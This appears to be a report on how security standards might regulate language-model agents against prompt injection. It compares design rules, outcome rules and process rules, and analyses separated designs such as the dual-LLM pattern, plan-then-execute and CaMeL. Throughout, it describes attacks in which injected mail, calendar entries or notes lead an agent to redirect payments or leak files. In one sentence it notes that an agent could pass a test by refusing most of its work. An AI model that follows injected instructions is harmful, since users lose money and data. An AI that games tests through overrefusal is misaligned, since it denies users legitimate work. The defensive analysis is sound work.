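# Design mandates and outcome-based requirements in security standards for language-model agents

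## The choice between naming a design and requiring a result

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending mail or running code, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle paperwork. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than its user or operator could have written, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text from an outsider that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. No known method of training or filtering reliably stops it.

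Writers of security standards can require agents to have a particular design, one that limits the damage when the model obeys the wrong person. They can instead require developers to demonstrate that their agents resist attack, and leave the design open. They can also combine the two, for example by requiring a result and accepting a named design as sufficient proof of it (a "deemed-to-satisfy" design).

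### Why injected instructions work

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists the parts of a typical agent: a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory and some way of planning. These parts work in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of any earlier steps. If the model's output calls for a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result and gives everything to the model again. An email the agent has just opened therefore sits in the same text as the request that led the agent to open it.

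The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers label the parts of the stream by source (developer, user, tool) and train models to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those labels affect which source the model in effect assigns to each token. They trained a classifier to infer that source from the model's internal state, then relabelled text written by real users as tool output. If the labels had determined the assigned source, the classifier would have stopped reporting "user". Across four models, it still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent.

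The same measure predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where the injected command registered least as user text, and 70 percent where it registered most. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, it is plausible that models treat text that sounds like the user as having the user's authority.

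Security engineers have seen a similar fault before in SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, for example in the name field. A careless program pastes that text into a command, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with placeholders and the values separately, so the database can never interpret the values as a command.

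In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned engineers not to expect the kind of fix for agents that works for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data sections, tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These measures make attacks harder, and David C recommends some of them, but somebody still has to manage the remaining risk.

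The NCSC article instead compares the language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model can do whatever the model's tools can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a suitable use for a language model.

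A standard can state the fix for SQL injection in one line, but nobody can yet name a fix for prompt injection that works inside the model. A standard that names a design to prevent prompt injection will therefore mostly specify how the software around the model is arranged.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, but only for models that put instructions and data into one shared representation without enforcing any separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to avoid that condition by training two small models to take the developer's instructions and the user's input in separate streams. Attacks succeeded less often on nearly every injection test than they did against versions of the same models trained on the same data in a single stream. Some attacks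 still succeeded, and models of four and seven billion parameters are far from a commercial agent. But a standard that assumed models must use a single stream could become outdated.

Nor does every attack work today. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported, about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded. Attacks hidden in content that an agent reads did better, at 3.77 percent on average. For an email assistant the second number is the one to watch, because mail costs nothing to send. If every message had the same independent chance, an outsider who sent twenty would have slightly better than even odds of one success. (Real attacks vary a great deal, so this is only a rough guide.)

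In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described a more encouraging trial, a public challenge to hijack an email assistant by writing to it. All of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026) credited the labs' training with making attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

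More training does not always help, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times. OpenAI calls robustness a "hard, open problem". Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

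### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an email assistant access to its inbox and its bank account. An employee asks the assistant to find the invoice from the company's paper supplier and pay it. The assistant searches the inbox, opens the messages that look relevant, takes the details from the invoice and calls the payment tool. Anyone who knows the inbox's address can send it a message.

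An outsider might send a message telling the assistant to pay a different account or forward last month's bank statements. This is prompt injection in the strict sense. The payment and the forwarding are both privileged actions, meaning they can do harm if an outsider chooses them.

Or the outsider might send no instruction, only a convincing invoice in the supplier's name with the wrong account number. The assistant then does what its user asked, and the money goes to a thief. Human clerks fall for this too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would still let attackers corrupt the details of an action through false data. A rule against injected instructions may therefore give no protection against forged invoices unless its author thinks to cover them.

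The six agencies describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

David C repeats a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot make payments from the company's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's mail should not be able to either. But this assistant's job is to read outside mail and then make payments, which it could not do if the principle were applied literally to a single model. Separated designs are meant to keep the task possible by dividing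 it, so that the part that reads untrusted content does not choose privileged actions.

### Four kinds of rule

The White House budget office (OMB, 2016) distinguishes performance standards from prescriptive ones in Circular A-119, its instructions to US federal agencies on the use of standards. A performance standard states required results "without stating the methods for achieving the required results". A prescriptive standard may specify the materials, the construction or the way to meet a requirement. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible and appropriate, and recognises that many standards mix the two.

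For agents, two categories are too few. The table gives four, each with a clause that a standard might contain for the invoice assistant. (The numbers in the outcome clause are only illustrative.)

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule (prescriptive) | The design or component | "The assistant shall fix its list of actions before it opens any message. A language model without tools shall read the messages and return only an invoice number, an amount and a due date." |
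| Structural rule | A property of how the system is built | "No content that an outsider could have written shall be able to start a payment or select the account that receives it." |
| Outcome rule (performance-based) | A result to be demonstrated | "Independent testers shall make 1,000 injection attempts, revising their attacks as they learn how the assistant responds. At most one attempt may cause a payment that the user did not request. The assistant shall complete at least 95 percent of a set of legitimate invoice tasks." |
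| Process rule (management-based) | Planning, assessment, testing or records | "Before deployment, and after every change of model or tools, the operator shall assess the risk of prompt injection, test for it, record the findings and name the person who accepts the remaining risk." |

The design clause combines two known techniques, plan-then-execute (the fixed list of actions) and a quarantined reader (the model without tools). It applies to the developer who builds the assistant; a company that buys one can comply only by choosing the right product. An auditor reads architecture documents, source code and settings to check whether the list of actions exists before the assistant opens the first message and whether the reader has no tools. This doesn't require attacking the assistant, and two competent auditors should reach the same verdict. But the verdict covers only what the clause names,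 so a developer could comply fully and still build an assistant that pays a forged invoice for ten times the proper sum.

The structural clause comes from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Willison (2025) quotes this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* from a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The developer again carries most of the burden, but an operator can break the property later, for instance by letting the assistant update the list of approved suppliers from incoming mail. An auditor has to trace every path from the inbox to the payment tool and check what blocks it. That takes more skill than looking for a named component, and the developer has to supply an argument as well as a diagram. But the clause allows designs that nobody had invented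 when the committee wrote it.

(The sample leaves out the amount on purpose. The amount has to come from the invoice, and an outsider may have written the invoice. A drafter who wants to cover it needs something further, such as a spending cap or a match against a purchase order.)

The structural clause would probably count as a performance standard under OMB's definitions, since it states a requirement and leaves the method open. Yet an auditor verifies it much as she would a prescriptive one, by looking at how the system is built. It has its own category because much of the disagreement between the two camps may be about such clauses, which each side can classify as its own kind of standard.

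Responsibility under the outcome clause falls on whoever submits the finished assistant for approval, usually the vendor, because the result depends on the model, the instructions and the tools together. The vendor may not control all of these. If another company supplies the model and ships a new version, last month's test was of a different product. An auditor reads the test report to learn who attacked the assistant, for how long and with what knowledge of the defence, and what counted as a success. Success can be hard to define. If the user asked for a supplier's invoice to be paid and the assistant paid a forged one, it is debatable whether that was a payment "that the user did not request".

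A larger worry is that nobody may currently be able to prove that an agent meets an outcome clause. In their 2026 guidance, the six agencies warned that the results of existing agent evaluations may change with small differences in wording and vary by scenario, and that the evaluations may capture real conditions only in part. They wrote that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

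Finally, operators must comply with the process clause, which an auditor checks by reading risk assessments and test records and interviewing the people who signed them. The clause suits every design and forces a company to reassess its risks when the model changes. But it also lets a company pass after finding a serious risk, documenting it carefully and accepting it. Whether that is a defect depends on who bears the loss, since a company may be risking its own money or money it holds for others.

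"Auditor" is imprecise in all four cases. OMB's term is "conformity assessment", which means demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration. The same clause can be strict or have almost no effect, depending on which of these a standard accepts.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

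Publishing these clauses does not by itself oblige anyone to follow them. A law is binding because a legislature, or a regulator acting under powers from one, made it and can punish a breach. A standard sets out rules or characteristics for common and repeated use, and the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, describes compliance with standards as voluntary. Guidance is advice, such as the six agencies' recommendation that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices from a live bank account does not seem to fit that description, but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the advice.

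Governments make voluntary standards binding in two main ways. A regulator can write a standard into a regulation, often just by citing its title, which gives its clauses legal force. A public buyer can write a standard into its contracts, and suppliers who want the business must then comply with a text that a private committee agreed on. OMB's circular counts both as "use" of a standard. A 1995 US statute requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-only ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

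The United States is doing something similar for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) records that Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 was enacted on 18 December 2025. The section orders the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then build the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it uses to check contractors' security. Contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department will have to comply.

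Drafters therefore cannot assume a clause will stay advisory. "Take appropriate measures against prompt injection" is tolerable as advice, because a sensible reader will work out which measures are appropriate. In a contract, it does not specify what the supplier must prove, and it leaves the buyer little ground to reject a bad product.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

In regulatory theory, the choice between a design mandate and an outcome-based requirement depends on whether an inspector can measure the result, whether firms know more than their regulator, and how fast the technology changes. These factors are general, and how they apply to language-model agents is a separate, technical question.

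Formal analysis gives narrower answers with more certainty. A proof can establish that, under a given design, no message can add an action to the assistant's list. The proof holds only as far as its assumptions do, and it does not protect against a programming mistake or a forged amount. Experimenters can cover some of what a proof leaves out by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wanted, and task success, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. But they can measure only the attacks they thought to try. Whether anyone could enforce an outcome clause depends on how much that limitation matters, so the testability of resistance needs separate evidence.

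Rules for encryption, access control and industrial systems have existed for decades, long enough for their flaws to show, while rules for agents are newer. The record of the older rules can show how named designs hold up over time and what companies do to satisfy an auditor. The comparison is inexact in some respects. For example, an agent's task, such as "handle my email", lacks the exact specification that an encryption algorithm has.

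The wording of current AI standards is good evidence of what committees could agree on but weak evidence of what works. People who advise standard-setters often know things about cost and enforcement that never appear in research papers. Some of them also have products to sell, so their arguments deserve more attention than their conclusions.

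## What regulatory theory says about design rules and outcome rules

Economists and lawyers developed most of this theory for smokestacks, meat plants and buildings. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classified rules by the stage they apply to. Process rules apply to planning, design rules to acting and outcome rules to output.

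If writing, checking and updating rules cost nothing, they argued, a government could get the best result with any of the three. It could write a design rule detailed enough to suit every factory, and revise it whenever somebody invented a better filter. Real governments have limited staff and information, so the choice depends on which rule they can get right with those limits. In this analysis, two conditions matter most. The first is how much it costs the government to measure the result, or something that tracks it closely. For example, a government can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. The second is how similar the regulated firms' operations are today, and whether their technology will stay much the same.

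| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Result cheap to measure | Design rule or outcome rule | Outcome rule |
| Result costly to measure | Design rule | Process rule |

Process rules fall in the bottom right corner mostly because the alternatives do badly there. Process rules at least draw on what firms know about their own operations. But Coglianese and Lazer call these benefits "just potential", since a firm that does not share the public goal can write a plan and neglect it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan reductions and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but does not require them to carry it out.

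US meat plants have had to identify and control their own contamination risks since the late 1990s. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a ground-beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002. Government inspectors took no action, and the company eventually recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of E. coli. This single case does not show whether the older inspections, which relied on sight and smell, would have done better.

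Language-model agents seem to belong in the right-hand column because an invoice assistant and a coding agent do different work with different tools, and vendors replace the underlying models within months. If there is no good way to measure agents' resistance to prompt injection, the scheme recommends process rules.

Agents' tasks vary enormously, but nearly all agents run the same loop of model and tools. Design rules work better when the group they cover is uniform, so a design rule about what may trigger a tool call should work better than one about handling invoices.

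### Measuring the result before the harm

The case for outcome rules is strongest for pollution that comes out of a factory pipe. The USDA Economic Research Service explains that emissions are the preferred basis for regulating such sources because they are easy to measure and closely tied to the damage. Farm runoff is difficult or impossible to observe, so the best basis for regulating it is less clear.

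The same difficulty arises with rare disasters. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers, distinguishes measured results from predicted ones. A monitor in a smokestack can measure emissions, but nobody can wait to see how often a reactor melts down, so the operator predicts the rate with a model. Such models cannot cover every scenario, and they rely on assumptions, such as how people will react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models and data favourably. A regulator can insist on approving the model, but detailed rules about modelling can have many of the same faults as a design rule.

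A test of an agent has something of both: a measurement of the testers' own attacks, and a prediction about everyone else's.

Design rules do not remove this uncertainty. Some workshop participants called a prescriptive rule a possible "fig leaf", because nobody may have examined how safe the required design is. The workshop summary suggests that design rules might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. An agent that can move money easily meets the first condition, but showing that existing technologies work well requires proofs and experiments.

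Even a measurable result may be the wrong one to require. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review), Coglianese recalls that US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not open the containers either, and some left their aspirin bottles open. Early air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but put children and smaller adults at added risk. An agent could likewise pass an injection test by refusing most of its work, which is why the sample outcome clause for the invoice assistant also required it to complete legitimate tasks.

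Firms can also cheat on outcome rules, as Volkswagen did when it evaded the US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese concluded that such rules work only where somebody can assure firms' performance.

Drafters also have to decide how precise to be. In Coglianese and Nash's example of plants beside a railway, a loose outcome rule might require that vegetation not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a tight one might require it to stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule is quick to write, but the railway and the inspector have to interpret it at every site. Writing the tight rule takes more work, but it is then easy to apply, provided that three feet is the right distance. When thousands of firms face the same question, it usually makes sense to answer it once in the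 rule.

Rules also differ in how close the required result is to the final goal. An aviation authority could require that aircraft not crash, or that their engines be powerful enough to reach cruising altitude quickly. Engine power is still a result, but a narrower one that an engineer can check before the aircraft carries passengers. Similarly, a structural rule for agents could require that no outsider's text can select the account that receives a payment. This is narrower than requiring that no money go to thieves, and an auditor can look for violations before anyone attacks.

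This theory rests more on reasoning than on empirical comparison. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature, asked colleagues and posted a request to an international mailing list, and found no systematic study comparing outcome rules with other kinds. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still described the case for outcome rules as "largely theoretical and conjectural" in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017).

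### Who knows more, and who can pay

Economists usually favour outcome rules because firms know their own technology better than any regulator does. Hueth and Melkonyan (2003) built a formal model in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* to find out when that argument fails.

In the model, a firm picks one of several technologies for controlling pollution and then spends an amount *a* on running it carefully. The probability of a pollution incident, π(*a*), falls as *a* rises. An incident costs society *D*. The firm itself bears only a private loss *d*, plus any penalty *w* that the regulator imposes. For a given technology, society would like the firm to minimise

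π(*a*) × *D* + *a*,

but the firm minimises

π(*a*) × (*d* + *w*) + *a*.

A regulator who can measure pollution could align the two by setting the penalty at *D* − *d*. The firm would then bear the full cost of its choices and would use its superior knowledge to pick the best technology. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If an incident does 40 units of harm and the firm's whole wealth is 10, the firm will take only as much care as a harm of 10 would justify, however large the fine on paper. (These numbers are invented.)

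Outcome rules therefore work best when pollution is easy to measure and the firm can afford the penalty needed to change its behaviour. Design rules work best when measurement is expensive and the regulator knows almost as much about the technology as the firm does. In the model, however, a firm under a design rule installs the required equipment but still has little reason to run it carefully. Hueth and Melkonyan find that adding inspections of day-to-day operation is worthwhile when inspections are cheap and the regulator's chosen technology is much better than the one the firm would have picked.

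A small vendor whose email assistant can make payments from its clients' bank accounts could easily cause losses larger than the company is worth. Fines after a theft may not influence such a vendor much, so a standard would have to rely more on requirements that apply before one happens.

The assumption that firms know more than the rule-makers is less reliable for agents than for factories. A leading AI developer surely knows more about its model than a standards committee does, but a ten-person company that buys a model, connects it to an inbox and sells the result may know less. Coglianese and Nash note that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told what to do than pay to find out. Trade associations and governments sometimes publish optional codes of practice for these firms, and those codes can then become the design rules that the outcome rule was supposed to replace.

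### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A 1986 review found that New Zealand's building controls were inefficient and discouraged cheaper methods. The Building Act of 1991 replaced them with an outcome-based system. According to May, the act stated broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose their methods. Owners could have the local authority or a private certifier confirm that a building met the code, and the authority had to accept the private certificate. The act did not require inspections during construction.

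Builders used the freedom to put up Mediterranean-style houses with a continuous outer skin, known as monolithic cladding, over untreated timber frames and with no cavity for water to drain away. When water got past the cladding, the frames rotted. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that the style and the untreated timber were separate choices, made at different times for different reasons. The changes gradually removed the defences that had kept ordinary houses dry.

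The symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but it became a national crisis only around 2002. Later estimates put the number of affected homes between 22,000 and 89,000, and the liability at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Many of the builders and architects had traded as limited companies that no longer existed, so local authorities, and then taxpayers, paid much of the bill. This is the limited-wealth problem in Hueth and Melkonyan's model, made worse by the several years between the fault and the claim.

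Verification failed in several ways. Neither local authorities nor private certifiers could judge how the new cladding would perform, and they had little guidance from higher authorities. Many of the certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could choose where to build and who would approve the building, which led to what May calls "a race to the bottom". One of the official inquiries also found that the code had no performance objective for shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture, so even a well-equipped inspector would have had no clear result to check.

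May does not conclude that outcome rules caused the disaster. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended the method until Canada updated its requirements, and US code writers revised theirs. May thinks New Zealand's old rules would probably not have prevented the leaks either, but that under those rules somebody would have caught them before they became a crisis. Both inquiries supported keeping the outcome-based approach. In 2004 New Zealand replaced the regime with one that Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes as still performance-based but more conservative.

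Zuccollo and Hensen even question whether the reform was a net loss. They cite a rough calculation by the economist Brent Layton, who put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms and found that a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have offset it. That calculation gives no evidence that the gain occurred, and such a gain would have done little for the owners of rotten houses.

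For agents, the case is a warning about the pace of change as much as about measurement. Zuccollo and Hensen observe that outcome rules fail when testing cannot keep up with innovation, and that prescriptive rules fail when their assumptions are wrong or incomplete. Fast change is a common argument against mandating a particular design, but it also makes older tests less informative.

### A cost comparison with invented numbers

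Suppose a standard will apply to 100 firms, and its authors are considering a particular secure design. For 70 firms the design suits the business and costs 2 units each. For the other 30 it fits badly and costs 20 each. If the design is mandatory and leaves no harm, the total is

70 × 2 + 30 × 20 = 740.

Under an outcome rule the 70 firms still choose the design, since it is cheap for them. The other 30 find a different measure that costs 6 each, so the firms together spend 70 × 2 + 30 × 6 = 320. But the test is imperfect. A share *m* of the 30 pass it while remaining insecure, and each of these does 40 units of harm. The total becomes

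320 + 30 × *m* × 40 = 320 + 1,200*m*.

This is less than 740 as long as *m* is below 35 percent. The outcome rule can be better than the mandate even with a rather bad test, because the mandate wastes so much money on firms it does not suit.

The answer depends on how much harm an insecure firm does and on what testing costs. If an insecure firm does 400 units of harm instead of 40, the outcome rule is cheaper only while *m* is below 3.5 percent. With harm at 40 units, a test that costs 2 units for each of the 100 firms lowers the limit on *m* from 35 to about 18 percent. If only the 30 firms that depart from the design have to take the test, the limit is 30 percent. Testing fewer firms is the attraction of what Coglianese and Nash call an equivalency clause, which requires a design but excuses a firm that can show that it performs as well by other means.

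Now suppose that the mandated design, which has worked perfectly so far, fails in 10 percent of the firms that use it, again at a harm of 40 each. The mandate then costs 740 + 10 × 40 = 1,140. Under the outcome rule, 7 of the 70 firms that chose the design also fail, which adds 280 and brings the total to 600 + 1,200*m*. The limit on *m* rises to 45 percent. Each percentage point of failure in the design raises the limit by one point, as long as the test misses those failures. If the test catches all 7 failures and repairs cost nothing, the limit rises to about 68 percent.

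The average also doesn't show whether firms fail separately or together. Ten separate mistakes in ten firms have the same expected harm as a 10 percent chance that somebody finds a flaw in the mandated design, but under the mandate that flaw would make all 100 firms fail at once, causing total harm of 4,000. Under the outcome rule, the 30 firms that built something else would escape, provided their measures did not share the flaw.

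The example's least realistic assumption is that *m* is fixed. A firm has a reason to buy a measure that costs 1 unit and does not work, instead of the one that costs 6, if the cheaper measure passes the test and somebody else bears the harm. The share of insecure firms then depends on how hard it is to pass the test with a measure that does not work and on who pays for a breach.

### Naming a design now or waiting

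Requiring a design early also gives up the chance to choose one later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value," and it is highest when a decision is hard to reverse and people expect to learn something important soon. Both may be true of agents. A required design is slow to replace once companies have built products around it and auditors have learned to check it, and researchers are still proposing new ways to separate instructions from data.

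Research on technical standards shows several ways in which an early choice can cause harm. The economists Thursby and Jensen studied governments that set a standard for a product nobody had yet invented. If somebody discovers an excluded product first, consumers lose by not having it, and the government then has a reason to abandon its rule. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, examined the single standard that the European Union required for second-generation mobile phones. They argue that firms sharing one standard tend to leave research to each other, so keeping two may be better for everyone. According to a paper from NIST, the US standards institute, standardisation makes an existing technology more efficient but can also prolong its life by discouraging investment in its successor.

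The cost example gives a rough value for waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that within a year somebody will find a design that protects all 100 firms for 320 units instead of 740. If the committee mandates the old design today, the firms spend 740 and, by assumption, never switch. If it waits, their expected spending is 530 (halfway between 320 and 740), which saves 210. But all 100 firms are unprotected during that year. If each has a probability *q* of suffering 40 units of harm, the expected loss is 4,000*q*, so waiting is worthwhile only if *q* is below 5.25 percent.

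The usual reply to the option-value argument is that insecure systems spread during the wait. Firms build products, train staff and sign contracts around whatever works today, and securing a finished product tends to cost more than designing it securely. If the delay adds 1 unit of rebuilding cost per firm, the advantage of waiting falls from 210 to 110 and the limit on *q* falls to 2.75 percent. The harm also grows if the number of firms grows during the year.

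Waiting to publish a standard may not keep the choice of design open, either. NIST points out that technologies become standardised without a published standard. If most vendors copy the first popular agent framework, the industry will have settled on a design that perhaps nobody chose for its security.

Delay doesn't guarantee that anyone learns, either. New Zealand's builders had used the new methods for years before the rot became obvious, and officials were slow to respond even then. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss a more deliberate approach, in which a regulator might approve the first thousand houses of a new type and watch them before deciding about the rest. They doubted that it would work for houses, partly because the trial would take too long. A limited release is more practical for agents, which can fail within days. But a trial of a few hundred agents may make the product look safer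 than it is, because thieves have less reason to study something that hardly anyone uses.

Option value is also a reason to avoid naming a design, rather than a reason to avoid having a rule. A committee could require today that no outsider's text be able to start a payment, and let vendors achieve this with today's separated designs or with some later kind of model. Acting early in this way would give up much less option value than naming a design now. But it would require auditors who could judge an unfamiliar design on its merits, which New Zealand's certifiers could not do.

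## What formal analysis shows about separated designs

Researchers have described about half a dozen agent designs that a standard could name. Most are separated designs, in which the part that reads untrusted content does not choose privileged actions. The assistant that finds and pays the paper supplier's invoice is a convenient test case for them.

### A reader without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a piece of ordinary software called the controller. A privileged planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined reader processes untrusted content but has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes messages between the two models. When outside text comes in, the controller stores it and gives the planner only a label for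 it, such as VAR1.

The invoice assistant would work like this:

1. The controller gives the employee's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for a search of the inbox. The controller runs the search, stores the messages as VAR1 and tells the planner only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the account number and the amount in VAR1. The controller stores the answers as VAR2 and VAR3.
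4. The planner calls the payment tool with VAR2 and VAR3, and the controller fills in the real values.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward last month's bank statements. The reader may well comply, but it can only write text, which the controller stores in VAR2. The planner never reads that text, so the statements are not forwarded.

Willison allowed one exception to the labels. If the reader has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. For example, it can safely pass on a yes-or-no answer to "Is this an invoice?", but not a summary. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the planner defeats the protection.

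It also has a gap that he had not noticed. The message could tell the reader to report the attacker's account number, which the controller would put into the payment call. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, which Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document. The reader takes Bob's address from a file of meeting notes, and an instruction hidden in the notes can replace that address with another.

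### Fixing the list of actions first

An agent that follows the plan-then-execute design lists all its actions before it reads any untrusted content. Software then works through the list and refuses anything not on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address, with the body still blank. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add an email to somebody else, but it can change the body of the email to the boss.

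The invoice assistant's list would consist of searching the inbox, opening the matching messages and making one payment, with the account and amount left blank. The order to forward bank statements fails because forwarding is not on the list. The attacker's account number still ends up in the payment because the model fills in the blanks after reading the mail.

The boss's address was safe only because the user supplied it before the agent read anything. The employee named a supplier but gave no account. If the company keeps a register of its suppliers' accounts, the list could specify payment to the account in the register, and no message could change where the money goes. But plan-then-execute doesn't require developers to write the list that way.

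*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow integrity from data flow security. An agent has control flow integrity if the planner alone fixes which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data flow security if untrusted data cannot manipulate the values passed to those functions or the values that the conditions test. Willison's two models and a fixed list of actions both provide control flow integrity but not data flow security, so neither stops untrusted data from supplying a wrong account number.

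### Checking where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close that gap. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, working from the user's request alone. For the invoice it might write:

```
messages = search_inbox("paper supplier")
invoice  = ask_reader("Find the account number and the amount", messages)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
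```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. Since `invoice` comes from `messages`, it inherits the tag that marks the inbox as its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, the values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

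The payment tool's policy might allow a payment only if the account number comes from the supplier register. When the interpreter reaches the third line, it finds that the number came from the inbox, and it blocks the payment or asks the employee. The wording of the message makes no difference, because the interpreter checks only where the number came from. This check also catches the forged invoice that contains no instruction.

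Unfortunately, the policy also blocks the genuine invoice, since that account number arrived by mail too. Either the program has to look the account up in the register, or the employee has to approve the payment, and an employee who approves thirty payments a day will probably stop reading them. In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues concede that somebody has to write and maintain the policies and that users tire of approving things. If the policy allows every payment, CaMeL protects against the wrong account number no better than plan-then-execute does.

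### The remaining patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results, so they cannot affect it. In map-reduce, a separate reader handles each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, and an attacker could get the same count by sending a real one. In code-then-execute, the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL. Context minimisation removes the user's words before the model composes its answer, which helps when the user may be the attacker, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

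Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining the patterns they catalogued, because no single one is likely to suffice for every use and every kind of attacker. A standard that required one pattern for all agents would go against this advice.

### Guarantees, assumptions and tasks out of reach

| Design | Guarantee | Assumptions | Tasks it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and quarantined reader (dual LLM) | Untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses actions | The controller passes on only labels and checked categories; the user's request contains no pasted attack | Those where the planner must understand free text to choose the next step |
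| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted content cannot add an action to the list | The agent writes the list before its first untrusted read and never rewrites it; software refuses everything else | Those whose steps become clear only along the way |
| CaMeL | The same, and no tool runs on a value whose origin the policy forbids | The interpreter tracks every dependency; the policy is right; each tool has a clear meaning | Those that need a step for which the planner wrote no branch |

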